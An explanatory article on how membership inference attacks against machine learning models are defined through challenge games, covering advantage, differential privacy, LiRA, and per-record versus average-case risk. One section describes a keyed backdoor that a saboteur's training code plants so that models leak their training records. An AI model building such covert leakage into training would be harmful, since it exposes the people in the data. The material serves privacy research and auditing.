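# Game-based definitions of membership inference against machine learning models

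## What membership inference is and how a challenge game defines it

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training set of a machine learning model. Suppose a hospital trains a model to recommend drug doses, using only the records of patients with one disease, and lets outside clinics query it. Anyone who has a patient's record and can establish that it was in the training set learns that the patient has the disease, even if the record does not state the diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) use a similar case to motivate the attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, and also warns that membership inference can be a building block for attacks that extract training data from a model.

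Shokri and colleagues confine the question of membership leakage to what a model reveals about people in its training set beyond what it reveals about an arbitrary member of the same population. If the dosing model has learned a link between a visible trait and a gene, that link doesn't count as membership leakage, because anyone can apply it to anyone in the population, including people the hospital never treated. A model that learned no such regularities would be useless. Most of the difficulty in defining the attack lies in making this comparison between training-set members and the wider population precise.

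### From pooled DNA to a game

The idea is older than its application to machine learning. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, asked whether one person's DNA was present in a mixture of DNA from many people. At each of several hundred thousand positions in the genome they took the person's own frequency Y of a gene variant (which can only be 0, ½ or 1), the frequency M of that variant in the mixture, and its frequency Pop in a reference population of similar ancestry. They then computed

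D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|.

A positive D means that the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. D at a single position is almost uninformative, but its average over all positions stays near zero for an outsider and rises above zero for a contributor, and a t-test separates the two. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, the method found every contributor, including people who had supplied only about 0.1% of the DNA, with no false positives. Genetic studies had been publishing pooled frequencies partly to mask individual participants, but Homer and colleagues concluded that pooling does not mask them.

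Shokri and colleagues studied membership inference against classifiers, models that return a probability for each of several classes. They trained models through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, without knowing the algorithms behind them, and attacked the models through the ordinary query interface. For models trained on 10,000 retail transaction records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's. On records of hospital stays in Texas, it was above 70%. They define the adversary's task as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set, using query access to the model. This definition doesn't specify where the record comes from or how often the right answer is "yes", and accuracy depends on both.

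Cryptographers define security through a game, a random experiment with fixed rules in which an adversary tries to guess a secret. *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2016) applied this approach to machine learning privacy. In its game, the adversary receives some information about a sample z and must guess τ(z), a function of z. The adversary's advantage is its success rate when it can query the model minus its success rate when it cannot. The paper mainly studies the inference of hidden attributes, such as a patient's genetic marker, but it notes that membership inference also fits this definition if τ(z) is 1 when z is in the training set and 0 otherwise. However, the game as written draws z from the training set, so τ(z) would always be 1 and an adversary could always guess correctly without the model. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*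 (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) adds the non-members that a membership game needs by flipping a coin to decide whether z comes from the training set or the general population.

### The parts of a game

A membership game has two players. The challenger runs the machine learning system and keeps a secret, and the adversary tries to guess it. In outline, one round goes like this:

1. The challenger obtains a training set S of n records, usually by drawing them independently from a data distribution D, and runs a training algorithm T on S to produce a model θ.
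2. The challenger flips a fair coin. The result is the membership bit b.
3. If b = 1, the challenger takes a challenge point z from S. If b = 0, the challenger takes z from a source of non-members, typically by a fresh draw from D.
4. The adversary receives z and some form of access to θ, and outputs a guess at b.

The adversary wins the round if the guess equals b. (Some authors, including Yeom and colleagues, use 0 for a member.) The draw of the data, the coin flip and usually the training are random, so the adversary wins with some probability. If z alone reveals nothing about b, an adversary without the model wins half the time, and any higher win rate is due to the model.

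Each step of the game can be defined in several ways, which Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) catalogued from published privacy games in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). If the challenger draws the target at random, the game measures the risk to an average record. If someone outside the game fixes the target beforehand, the game measures the risk to that record. If the adversary chooses the target, presumably an outlier, the game measures the worst case. These risks can differ widely, because an attack that does no better than chance across a population may still work well on a few unusual people. The same options exist for the training set, and in some games the adversary contributes part of it, as a malicious user of a real service might.

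The game also specifies what the adversary can see. With black-box access, it can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The interface may return a probability for every class or just the winning label, and the challenger can cap the number of queries. With white-box access, the adversary has the model itself, including its weights, as when a company ships a model to its customers' devices. Grey-box access is in between. For example, the adversary might know the architecture or the public model the developers started from. White-box access can never hurt the adversary, but it may not help much. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) argues that black-box attacks are nearly as effective because the optimal attack depends mainly on the model's loss, a measure of its error on the target. This argument applies only if the interface returns probabilities, since a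 label alone does not determine the loss.

The adversary's side information matters at least as much. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives the adversary the target record's correct label and the ability to draw fresh records from D, which is enough to train imitations of the target model. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) studies an adversary that can query only one model and cannot train others, and describes this as the most realistic setting. Most games set no limit on computing power, so a claim that no adversary can win covers attackers with more computing power than any that exist, while a measured attack covers only what the researchers had the computing power to run.

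### True positives, false positives and advantage

Two rates describe an adversary's record. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that it calls members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it calls members. Yeom and colleagues define the adversary's advantage so that it equals the difference:

Advantage = TPR − FPR.

With a fair coin, the probability of a correct guess is ½·TPR + ½·(1 − FPR), which equals ½ + ½·(TPR − FPR). The advantage, TPR − FPR, is therefore 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1. It is 0 for an adversary who guesses blindly and 1 for one who is always right.

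Suppose the game runs for 1,000 rounds, and the coin yields 500 members and 500 non-members. The adversary answers "member" for 300 of the members and 200 of the non-members, so its TPR is 0.6, its FPR is 0.4 and its advantage is 0.2. It is right in 300 + 300 = 600 rounds, an accuracy of 0.6, and 2 × 0.6 − 1 also gives 0.2. A more cautious adversary, who answers "member" for 100 of the members and none of the non-members, has the same advantage, although all of its "member" answers are correct. Carlini and colleagues regard that kind of attack as the greater threat, so they score attacks by their TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%.

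If the coin is not fair, an adversary can guess correctly more than half the time from prior knowledge alone. Salem and colleagues give a general formula for advantage that accounts for this, (P − G)/(1 − G), where P is the adversary's probability of guessing correctly and G is the probability it could reach from prior knowledge alone. For example, if 90% of the targets are members, an adversary who always answers "member" is right 90% of the time and has an advantage of zero.

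### Differential privacy

Membership games measure leakage. Differential privacy (DP) is the standard way of promising a limit on it, and it is a property of the training algorithm, not of any one model. A training algorithm T satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and for every set Y of possible models,

Pr[T(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(S′) ∈ Y] + δ.

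Under differential privacy, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. NIST interprets δ as the probability that information leaks by accident. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure. Changing a record can mean replacing it with another, as in the definition that Yeom and colleagues use, or adding or removing one.

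The definition limits membership inference, although it mentions no adversary. Let Y be the set of models on which some adversary would answer "member" for a given target. The inequality then limits how much more often the adversary can give that answer when the target is in the training set than when another record replaces it. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. According to NIST, the US Census Bureau's 2020 release used ε = 19.61, which corresponds to a factor of more than 300 million. Actual leakage may be far below this limit, because the mathematical analysis of a training algorithm is often loose. So NIST recommends that developers supplement the theory with audits, in which someone attacks the model and measures how well the attack does.

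### The loss-threshold attack and LiRA

The simplest attack in common use needs one query. A classifier's loss on a record is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 if p is 99%, and 0.69 if p is 50%. Training reduces the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests membership. The adversary answers "member" whenever the target's loss is below a threshold, which according to NIST is usually the average loss on the training records. Yeom and colleagues also analyse a rule that amounts to answering "member" whenever the model labels the target correctly, which is cruder still. The TPR of that rule is the model's accuracy on its training data and the FPR is its accuracy on new data, so the advantage is exactly the difference between the two accuracies. This is the plainest link between membership leakage and overfitting, the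 tendency of a model to do better on its training data than on new data.

A single loss threshold for all records can fail badly at identifying members, even among the records with the lowest loss. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and reached 92% accuracy on new images. The loss-threshold attack was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss. Many images are easy to classify, so the model has low loss on them whether or not they were in its training set. The 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members, as the attack predicted.

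The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), proposed by Carlini and colleagues, fits a separate test for each record. It uses reference models, also called shadow models, which Shokri and colleagues had introduced. The adversary trains these models on similar data and therefore knows their training sets. To test a target z, the adversary trains many reference models, half with z in the training set and half without. It obtains the probability p that each model assigns to z's correct label and converts p to the score log(p/(1 − p)), which is roughly normally distributed. It then fits one normal distribution to the scores of the models trained with z and another to the scores of those trained without it. The adversary computes the same score for the model under attack and divides the score's density under the first distribution by its density under the second. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the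 adversary answers "member". By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test on the likelihood ratio achieves the highest possible TPR at any given FPR. LiRA only approximates this optimal test, since it replaces the whole model with one score and assumes that the scores are normally distributed.

Two invented images show the difference. The first image is hard. Its scores average 6 when it is in the training set and 2 when it is not, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model under attack gives it a score of 5, so the likelihood ratio is e^4, or about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. The second image is easy. Its scores average 6.2 and 6.0, with the same standard deviation, and the model gives it a score of 6.5. The ratio is about 1.08, which is hardly evidence of membership. The loss-threshold attack would rank the second image as the more likely member, because the model is more confident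 about it.

On CIFAR-10, with 256 reference models, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%, while the loss threshold identified 0.0%. Overall accuracy differed much less, at 63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the loss threshold. LiRA requires more computation, but one batch of reference models can serve many targets if each target is in half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues also describe an "offline" version that needs less computation. The adversary trains only models without the target, ahead of time, and measures how unlikely the observed score would be for a non-member. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) summarises a later attack, RMIA, which needs fewer reference models because it compares the target with many other records from the population.

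*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that LiRA with 128 reference models can succeed against pre-trained language models, which are much larger than its earlier targets. But *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds the attack's effectiveness overstated. When developers guard properly against overfitting and members are a realistic minority of the candidates, the share of LiRA's "member" verdicts that are correct drops substantially from nearly all, although its scores still rank records by risk fairly well.

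### Many games under one name

Salem and colleagues say that membership inference has no canonical game, though researchers still tend to treat the definition as settled. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), for instance, adopts the game of Carlini and colleagues as the canonical formulation. Salem and colleagues reviewed the peer-reviewed papers that cited either Wu and colleagues or Yeom and colleagues up to August 2022, and their comparison lists nine games for membership inference alone. Some of the games they examined are the same experiment in different notation. Others differ in a single line, such as the one that sets the odds of the coin or chooses the target, and Salem and colleagues found that such small differences can change what a game means and "substantially alter results".

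## The average-case game, with random training sets and random targets

Most evaluations of membership inference follow the experiment that Yeom and colleagues defined. The challenger starts afresh in every round, with a new training set, a new model and a new target. With b = 1 for a member, a round runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws S, a list of n independent records from D, and trains the model θ = T(S).
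2. The challenger flips a fair coin to get b.
3. If b = 1, the challenger picks one of the n positions in the list at random and takes the record there as the challenge point z. If b = 0, the challenger draws z afresh from D.
4. The adversary receives z, θ, n and D, and guesses b.

The adversary knows the distribution D but not the training set S. Its advantage is an average over every random choice in the game, including S, the randomness of training and the target z. The result therefore describes the training algorithm at a given n and D, not any particular trained model.

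### An equivalent game

Salem and colleagues give a second version, in which the coin decides what goes into the training set:

1. The challenger draws n − 1 records from D and flips a fair coin to get b.
2. The challenger draws two more records, z and z′, from D.
3. If b = 1, the challenger adds z to the n − 1 records. If b = 0, the challenger adds z′ instead. The challenger then trains θ on the n records.
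4. The adversary always receives z, along with θ, and guesses b.

Any given adversary does equally well in both games. When b = 1, the training set in both games consists of n independent draws from D, and z is one of them, each equally likely to be the target. (If T is sensitive to the order of the records, the challenger must put z at a random position.) When b = 0, the training set in both games is again n independent draws from D, and z is a further draw not used in training. The coin is fair in both games, so b, θ and z have the same joint distribution, and whether a given adversary wins depends only on these three.

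The second version is useful in proofs because it compares two training sets that differ in one record, as differential privacy does. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) uses a third version for the same purpose. Its challenger trains the model, draws a member and a non-member, and only then flips the coin to decide which to show.

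### Leakage through the model alone

The best argument for the average-case game is that an adversary without the model can do no better than guess. A member is a random pick from a list of independent draws from D, so before anyone looks at the model it has the distribution D. A non-member has the same distribution. For every possible z, then,

Pr[z | b = 1] = Pr[z | b = 0],

and since the coin is fair, the probability that b = 1 given z is exactly ½. Knowing n and D doesn't help either, because neither depends on the coin. Suppose a hospital mostly treats older patients. The target's age tells the adversary nothing, because the non-members come from the same elderly population. Any advantage must come from θ.

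A small drawback of this property is that a fresh draw from D may already be in S, and the game still counts it as a non-member. The highest possible advantage is therefore 1 − μ, where μ is the probability that this happens. Yeom and colleagues expect μ to be tiny in practice. Some later games, including the one in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, exclude training records from the non-members, so the equality above no longer holds exactly for them.

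### Advantage and generalisation error

The game also has a direct connection to learning theory. The average generalisation error of a training algorithm is the model's expected loss on new data minus its expected loss on its own training data:

R_gen = E[ℓ(θ, z), z from D] − E[ℓ(θ, z), z from S],

where both expectations also average over the draw of S and the randomness of training. These are the two cases of the game, b = 0 and b = 1.

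Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and some bound B. Yeom and colleagues consider an adversary that queries the model on z, computes the loss ℓ, and answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B and "member" otherwise. Its two rates are

TPR = 1 − E[ℓ(θ, z), z from S]/B,

FPR = 1 − E[ℓ(θ, z), z from D]/B.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

Advantage = (E[ℓ(θ, z), z from D] − E[ℓ(θ, z), z from S])/B = R_gen/B.

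If B is 2 and the average loss is 0.2 on training data and 0.5 on new data, the advantage is (0.5 − 0.2)/2 = 0.15. If the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, B is 1 and the attack reduces to the correct-label rule, whose advantage is the gap between training and test accuracy.

The theorem is about one crude adversary, so it gives a lower bound on the advantage that the best adversary can gain against an overfitted model. It requires the loss to have an upper bound, which the common loss −log p lacks. For regression models with normally distributed errors, Yeom and colleagues derive a different formula, in which the advantage depends only on the ratio of the errors' standard deviation on new data to that on training data. The advantage is 0 if the ratio is 1, about 0.32 if it is 2, and close to 1 if it is very large.

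These formulas were reasonably accurate on real data. Yeom and colleagues trained linear regressions and decision trees on gene measurements from rat eyes, records of patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, and Netflix film ratings. Averaged over 100 random splits into training and test data, the measured advantage matched the formula when the adversary knew both standard deviations.

They also ran the loss-threshold attack on image classifiers, with the average training loss as the threshold. The attack identified over 99% of members in every case. On an even mix of members and non-members, its "member" labels were correct 50.5% of the time on MNIST (handwritten digits), 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs. These figures correspond to advantages of roughly 0.02, 0.55 and 0.85. The theory predicts this order, since the MNIST models barely overfit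 and the CIFAR-100 models overfit heavily.

### What the membership bit belongs to

Humphries and colleagues defend the average-case game as more realistic. They contrast it with a "strong-adversary" game, in which the adversary knows n − 1 of the training records and both candidates for the last place, and the coin decides which candidate the challenger adds. They think this adversary knows far too much. They also object that the coin determines the model, so that Pr(θ | b) ≠ Pr(θ). In practice, the owner trains once, and somebody later asks whether a particular record was in the training set. The bit b is then a property of z, not of the model, so Pr(θ | b) = Pr(θ). This also holds in Yeom and colleagues' experiment, because the challenger trains the model before flipping the coin.

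The argument of Humphries and colleagues is a good one against fixing the data, but it doesn't favour one order of steps over another. In the version by Salem and colleagues, the coin is flipped before training and determines what the model is trained on, yet no adversary can tell the two versions apart. Pr(θ | b) = Pr(θ) holds there too, because the challenger trains on n independent draws whichever way the coin falls. In the strong-adversary game, the coin affects the distribution of models because the rest of the training set and both candidates stay fixed.

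The premise that the owner trains once also counts against part of the average-case game, because that game draws a new training set for every question about membership. Taken literally, the premise describes a game with one model.

### The released-model game

Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, define such a game by giving each random choice a seed and specifying whether that seed is fresh in every round or fixed throughout. In the average-case game, all seeds are fresh. In the released-model game, the seeds for the training set S and for training are fixed, so S and the model stay the same and only the coin and the target change between rounds.

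According to Ye and colleagues, games like this are widely used to audit models that companies offer as a service. A researcher also plays such a game in a simple experiment by splitting a dataset at random, training one model on one part, and scoring an attack on records from both parts. Humphries and colleagues regard the random split as a simulation of the average-case game. That is fair for the split itself, but results from a single model describe only that model. Many experiments fall between the two games. Yeom and colleagues averaged over 100 splits for their regressions and trees, and Ye and colleagues averaged the results of most of their attacks over ten target models.

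Let Adv(θ) be an adversary's advantage in the game where S and θ are fixed. The average-case advantage is the mean of Adv(θ) over the training sets and models that the challenger might have drawn. Testing more targets on one model gives a more precise estimate of Adv(θ), but it doesn't measure how much Adv(θ) varies between models. Suppose a training algorithm produces a model with an advantage of 0.5 in one run out of ten and 0 in the rest. Its average-case advantage is 0.05, although none of the ten models has that advantage. A researcher comparing two training algorithms needs the mean, but an owner deciding whether to release a model needs Adv(θ) for that model.

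The link with overfitting also holds when the model is fixed. With S held constant, the same derivation gives an advantage equal to the model's average loss on new data minus its average loss on its n training records, all divided by B.

The proof that the target alone reveals nothing no longer holds. The members are now the same n records in every round, so an adversary with that list built in would win almost every round without looking at the model. Salem and colleagues warn about this problem in games with fixed or adversarially chosen targets. If a game's parameters determine the right answer, a claim about all adversaries is void, because one of them has the answer hard-coded. The released-model game can therefore measure how well a particular attack does if the attack's designer did not know S, but it can't establish that no adversary would succeed.

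When the model is fixed, the adversary can also calibrate the attack's threshold to that model. Ye and colleagues describe an attack that computes the model's loss on fresh records from the population and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these losses, say 5%, fall below it. This controls the false positive rate on the released model without any reference models. On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, they compared it with an attack that needs far more computation because it takes its thresholds from 999 shadow models. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the two attacks classified 97% of members the same way, and each identified only 6.6% of members.

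Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, point to another mismatch between the game as defined and the experiments. The game has one target per round, but researchers test many targets on the same model. Before the adversary sees the model's outputs, knowing that one record was in S doesn't help it guess whether another was, but after it sees them, it may. Suppose two targets are near-copies of each other and the model is unusually confident about both. Training on either one could explain this, so if the adversary learns that the first was in S, it has less reason to think the second was too.

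Du and colleagues therefore define a game in which the adversary receives the whole set of targets and returns the subset it believes to be members. Their attack runs an existing attack, assumes the most confident predictions are correct, trains new reference models on that basis, and tests the remaining targets again. On MNIST, at a false positive rate of 0.001%, it increased the true positive rate of LiRA more than fivefold. Scoring each target separately can thus understate what an adversary could learn from one released model.

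### Averages and exposed individuals

The main objection to both games is that they average over targets. Suppose a model has 10,000 training records, and an attack labels ten of them "member" and never labels anyone else that way. Its TPR is 0.001, its FPR is 0 and its advantage is 0.001. An owner who sees only the advantage would conclude that the model leaks almost nothing, although the attack reveals with certainty that ten people were in the training set.

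Ye and colleagues argue that the average-case game also leads researchers towards attacks that miss such people. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that the best test in this game approximately applies the same loss threshold to every record. Such a threshold picks up signals common to most members of most models, and they think this is why these attacks track overfitting so closely. The result doesn't guarantee optimality, and they don't claim it does. LiRA beat the loss threshold on overall accuracy too, so scoring attacks by their average accuracy doesn't force researchers to use a crude one.

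Their experiments on Purchase-100 show that crude attacks can miss many members that stronger attacks catch. At a 5% false positive rate, the single-threshold attacks caught 6.6% of members, while an attack with a separate threshold for each record caught 20.4%. A "leave-one-out" attack, which retrains the model on every training record except the target, caught 81.6%. An auditor has the other training records this attack requires, but an outsider is unlikely to have them.

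Ye and colleagues then looked at which records the attacks disagreed on, at a looser false positive rate of 30% and over 50 models trained on the same 5,000 records. The record-specific attack usually caught about 450 records that the cruder attacks usually missed. These records were the most exposed of the groups they compared. The leave-one-out attack scored as high as 0.984 at distinguishing models trained with such a record from models trained without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The records also tended to have high loss even when they were in the training set, so a single threshold misclassified them as non-members. The natural remedy is to hold the record fixed and measure the risk to it alone.

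Defenders of average measures can reply that some adversaries don't target anyone in particular. Yeom and colleagues describe adversaries who want a few facts about as many people as possible and have no special knowledge of any of them. The average is a sensible measure of the harm from such adversaries.

A broader reply is that the danger to individuals is overstated. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) set conditions for counting an attack as a real threat. Among other things, the target model must not be overfitted and must be accurate enough to deploy, and the attack must be reliable and must not require too many resources. They find that none of the prominent attacks meets all the conditions, and conclude that developers who use these attacks to measure risk may sacrifice accuracy for defences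 they don't need.

This is a reasonable warning against treating every published attack as a practical danger, but it doesn't answer the objection about averages. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge research showing that some records stay vulnerable even when the model is not overfitted. Their limit for "not overfitted" is a gap of ten percentage points between training and test accuracy, and at that limit the correct-label rule still has an advantage of 0.1. They also cite evidence that the records an attack flags as vulnerable often change when the developer retrains the model. That would matter if the developer released many models, but it doesn't protect the people whose records are exposed by the one model that is released.

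### Leakage without overfitting

Yeom and colleagues prove that good generalisation, which the reply also relies on, does not always protect against membership inference. They construct a training algorithm and an adversary that share a few secret keys. Each key turns each training record into a scrambled input and an arbitrary label. The algorithm makes the model return these labels on the scrambled inputs and otherwise behave as usual. To test a target, the adversary scrambles it with every key, queries the model on the results, and answers "member" if all the returned labels match those the keys produce.

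A non-member passes this test only by luck. With ten classes and three keys, the chance is about one in a thousand. In general, if a label takes m bits and there are k keys, the advantage is

1 − μ − 2^(−mk),

which is close to the maximum of 1 − μ. Ordinary users almost never submit one of the scrambled inputs, so the model's accuracy on new data hardly changes, and neither does its generalisation error. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded, that there are finitely many possible inputs, and that each input has only one correct label.

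Yeom and colleagues also tried this on real image classifiers, using three keys to add scrambled records to the training data. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. In the larger networks, the adversary's advantage was at least 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CIFAR-100. These networks' training accuracy exceeded their test accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on MNIST and by at least 80 on CIFAR-100, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The ordinary loss-threshold attack achieved an advantage of only about 0.02 on MNIST.

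This kind of leak requires a saboteur, such as the supplier of a training library or a cloud service. But models trained without sabotage can also leak, even with little overfitting. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) reports attacks that identified individual training records, including those of cancer patients, from models that generalised well. Some of the attacks worked without querying the model on the target's own record, and some worked even though the developers had used regularisation, a standard way to limit overfitting. The paper concludes that overfitting contributes to leakage but is not its fundamental cause. Shokri and colleagues had already suspected this because different types of model leaked to different degrees.

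A smaller gap between training and test accuracy also doesn't reliably mean less leakage. *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization* (2022) finds that attacks are more accurate on models with a larger gap when all the models are pooled, but that the relationship reverses among models with the same type of architecture. A developer who narrows the gap without changing the type of architecture therefore can't assume that the new version leaks less.

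## Games that fix one record to measure individual risk

A game with a fixed target record can measure how much a hospital's model reveals about a particular patient. The challenger trains many models with the patient's record and many without it, and the adversary has to tell the two groups apart. The resulting true and false positive rates are specific to that record. In the average-case game, the advantage is a mean over everyone who might have been a patient, so it doesn't measure any one patient's risk.

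The usual argument for such games is that an organisation owes privacy to each person, and can't make up for exposing one patient by protecting the other 99 especially well. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, start from the premise that privacy is not an average-case matter. Differential privacy rests on the same idea, since its inequality must hold for every record. Such games also have practical uses, and Ye and colleagues cite earlier researchers who fixed the target to attack a few vulnerable records with high precision, or to compare the risks to different subgroups.

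### What the two games hold fixed

Ye and colleagues define two games in which the target z stays the same in every round. In the fixed-record game, a round runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws a fresh training set S of n records from D and trains a model θ₀ = T(S).
2. The challenger adds z to S and trains another model, θ₁ = T(S ∪ {z}), with fresh randomness.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin to get b.
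4. The adversary receives z and the model θ_b, and guesses b.

Because the challenger redraws S each time, the result averages over the other records in the training set and over the randomness of training, but not over targets.

The fixed-record-and-dataset game has the same steps, except that the challenger draws S once and reuses it in every round, so there are only two possible training sets, one with z and one without. The models still vary between rounds because training is random. A neural network, for instance, starts from random weights and usually processes its data in random order. Ye and colleagues describe the result as conditional leakage, meaning leakage about z given the other records in the training set. Auditors of differentially private algorithms often use this game with a deliberately extreme record and dataset, which makes it a worst-case game.

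The games are related by simple averaging. Let a(z, S) be a given adversary's advantage when the target z and the other records S are both fixed. Then

fixed-record advantage = E[a(z, S)], averaging over S,

average-case advantage = E[a(z, S)], averaging over S and z.

The second line is exact if the challenger replaces z with another draw from D when b = 0, as in Salem and colleagues' version of the average-case game. Ye and colleagues have the challenger add z instead, so the two training sets differ in size by one record. This seldom matters when n is large.

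The quantity a(z, S) can depend heavily on S. A 95-year-old's record may stand out in a training set where everyone else is under 70, and the model may fit that record in a way that reveals its presence. If S contains several other patients of similar age and history, the model learns much the same thing with or without the record. The fixed-record game combines these cases into one number.

An adversary can't hard-code the right answer for a fixed target here, as it could in the released-model game, because the coin decides what goes into the training set. But when S is also fixed, a claim about all possible adversaries covers one with all of S built in, so the best adversary in the fixed-record-and-dataset game effectively knows every other training record.

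### LiRA's test and the game that scores it

LiRA suits the fixed-record game because it tests each record separately, using models trained with and without that record. In the paper that introduced LiRA, however, Carlini and colleagues define a game that draws the target again in every round. Ye and colleagues class this game as average-case.

The test is nevertheless the right one for that game. The adversary sees z before guessing, so it can use a different rule for each target. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test compares the probability of everything the adversary sees, θ and z together, under b = 1 and b = 0. In the average-case game z has the same distribution in both cases, so its probability cancels:

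Pr[θ, z | b = 1] / Pr[θ, z | b = 0] = Pr[θ | z, b = 1] / Pr[θ | z, b = 0].

LiRA approximates the ratio on the right-hand side. An adversary who wants the best average result should therefore treat each record separately. Ye and colleagues derive a single loss threshold for the average-case game because they make simplifying assumptions.

The mismatch between the test and the game appears in the error rates. Take again the hard image that scores 6 on average as a member and 2 as a non-member, and the easy one that scores 6.2 and 6.0, all with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the adversary answers "member" whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 55. The hard image must then score above 5, which happens in 84% of models trained with it and 0.13% of models trained without it. The easy image would have to score above 26, so the adversary never answers "member" for it. If there are 99 easy images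 for every hard one, the average-case game gives a TPR of 0.84% and an FPR of about 0.001%. Both are about a hundredth of the rates for the hard image, and all the false positives concern that image.

An attack with an FPR of 0.1% in an average-case experiment may therefore wrongly identify some non-members as members much more often than one time in a thousand, and others never.

Pooling records is still useful because it lets researchers measure a low false positive rate (FPR) with far fewer models. One model and 25,000 non-members are enough to measure a pooled FPR of 0.1%. To measure the same rate for a single record, a researcher needs thousands of models trained without it. With 256 models, half of them trained without the record, the smallest nonzero FPR the experiment can measure is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%.

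### One patient in a published average

For a neural network, nobody can write down the distribution of models trained with and without a given record. Azize and Basu therefore study a much simpler release, the average of a dataset. A hospital might publish the mean of each of d measurements over n patients. The adversary knows one patient's measurements and tries to determine whether that patient was among the n.

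Their game is a fixed-record game with replacement. The challenger draws n records from D and, if b = 1, overwrites a randomly chosen one with z. They prove that the best adversary's advantage equals the total variation distance between the output distributions with and without z. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outputs.

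For the average, one can work the distance out. Start with a single measurement that has mean μ and standard deviation σ in the population. Without z, the published average is roughly normal, with centre μ and standard deviation σ/√n. With z, one of the n values is fixed, so the centre moves by (z − μ)/n while the spread hardly changes. Measured in standard deviations of the average, the shift is

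((z − μ)/n) / (σ/√n) = (z − μ)/(σ√n).

With d independent measurements, the squared shifts add up to

m = (1/n) · Σ (z_j − μ_j)²/σ_j².

The sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the record from the population mean, which is the ordinary squared distance after dividing each measurement by its standard deviation. Azize and Basu call m the leakage score.

The adversary now has to distinguish two normal distributions whose centres are √m standard deviations apart. The best rule is to draw the line halfway between them. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, the TPR is Φ(√m/2) and the FPR is 1 − Φ(√m/2), so

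Advantage = 2Φ(√m/2) − 1.

This derivation assumes that the averages are normal. Azize and Basu prove that the log-likelihood ratio becomes normal in the limit even if the underlying data are not. Their proof assumes that the measurements are independent and not too heavy-tailed, and that n and d grow in proportion.

For a typical record, each term of the sum averages 1, so m is about d/n. If the hospital publishes 400 averages over 10,000 patients, a typical patient has m = 0.04, and the best adversary's advantage is 2Φ(0.1) − 1, or about 0.08. A patient who is ten times as far from the mean on every measurement has m = 4 and an advantage of 2Φ(1) − 1, or about 0.68. Now suppose that 1% of patients are like this and the rest are typical. The average advantage is

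0.99 × 0.080 + 0.01 × 0.683 ≈ 0.086.

Without the outliers, the average advantage would be 0.080 instead of 0.086. An auditor who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect that, for one patient in a hundred, the adversary guesses correctly 84% of the time.

The 1% figure is invented, and it fits poorly with the theorem's assumptions. When measurements are numerous and independent, randomly drawn patients have similar distances, and outliers this extreme almost never occur. Real populations contain them partly because measurements are related, as when a severe illness disturbs many blood values at once. The formula holds for any fixed target, but a population with many of these outliers probably violates the independence that the proof requires.

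People with typical records can also be exposed. If a genetic study publishes frequencies at 10,000 independent positions for 1,000 participants, a typical participant has m = 10, which gives the attacker an advantage of about 0.89. This helps explain how Homer and colleagues could detect contributors whose DNA was not unusual, since they used far more positions than there were people in each mixture.

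Azize and Basu also calculate the effect of two defences. The first is to add random noise to the averages. Noise with variance γ²/n, added to an average whose own variance is σ²/n, multiplies m by σ²/(σ² + γ²). When γ = σ, this halves m. The typical patient's advantage falls from 0.080 to 0.056 and the outlier's from 0.68 to 0.52, so the outlier remains badly exposed. The second defence is sub-sampling, in which the hospital averages only a random fraction ρ of the data, which multiplies m by ρ.

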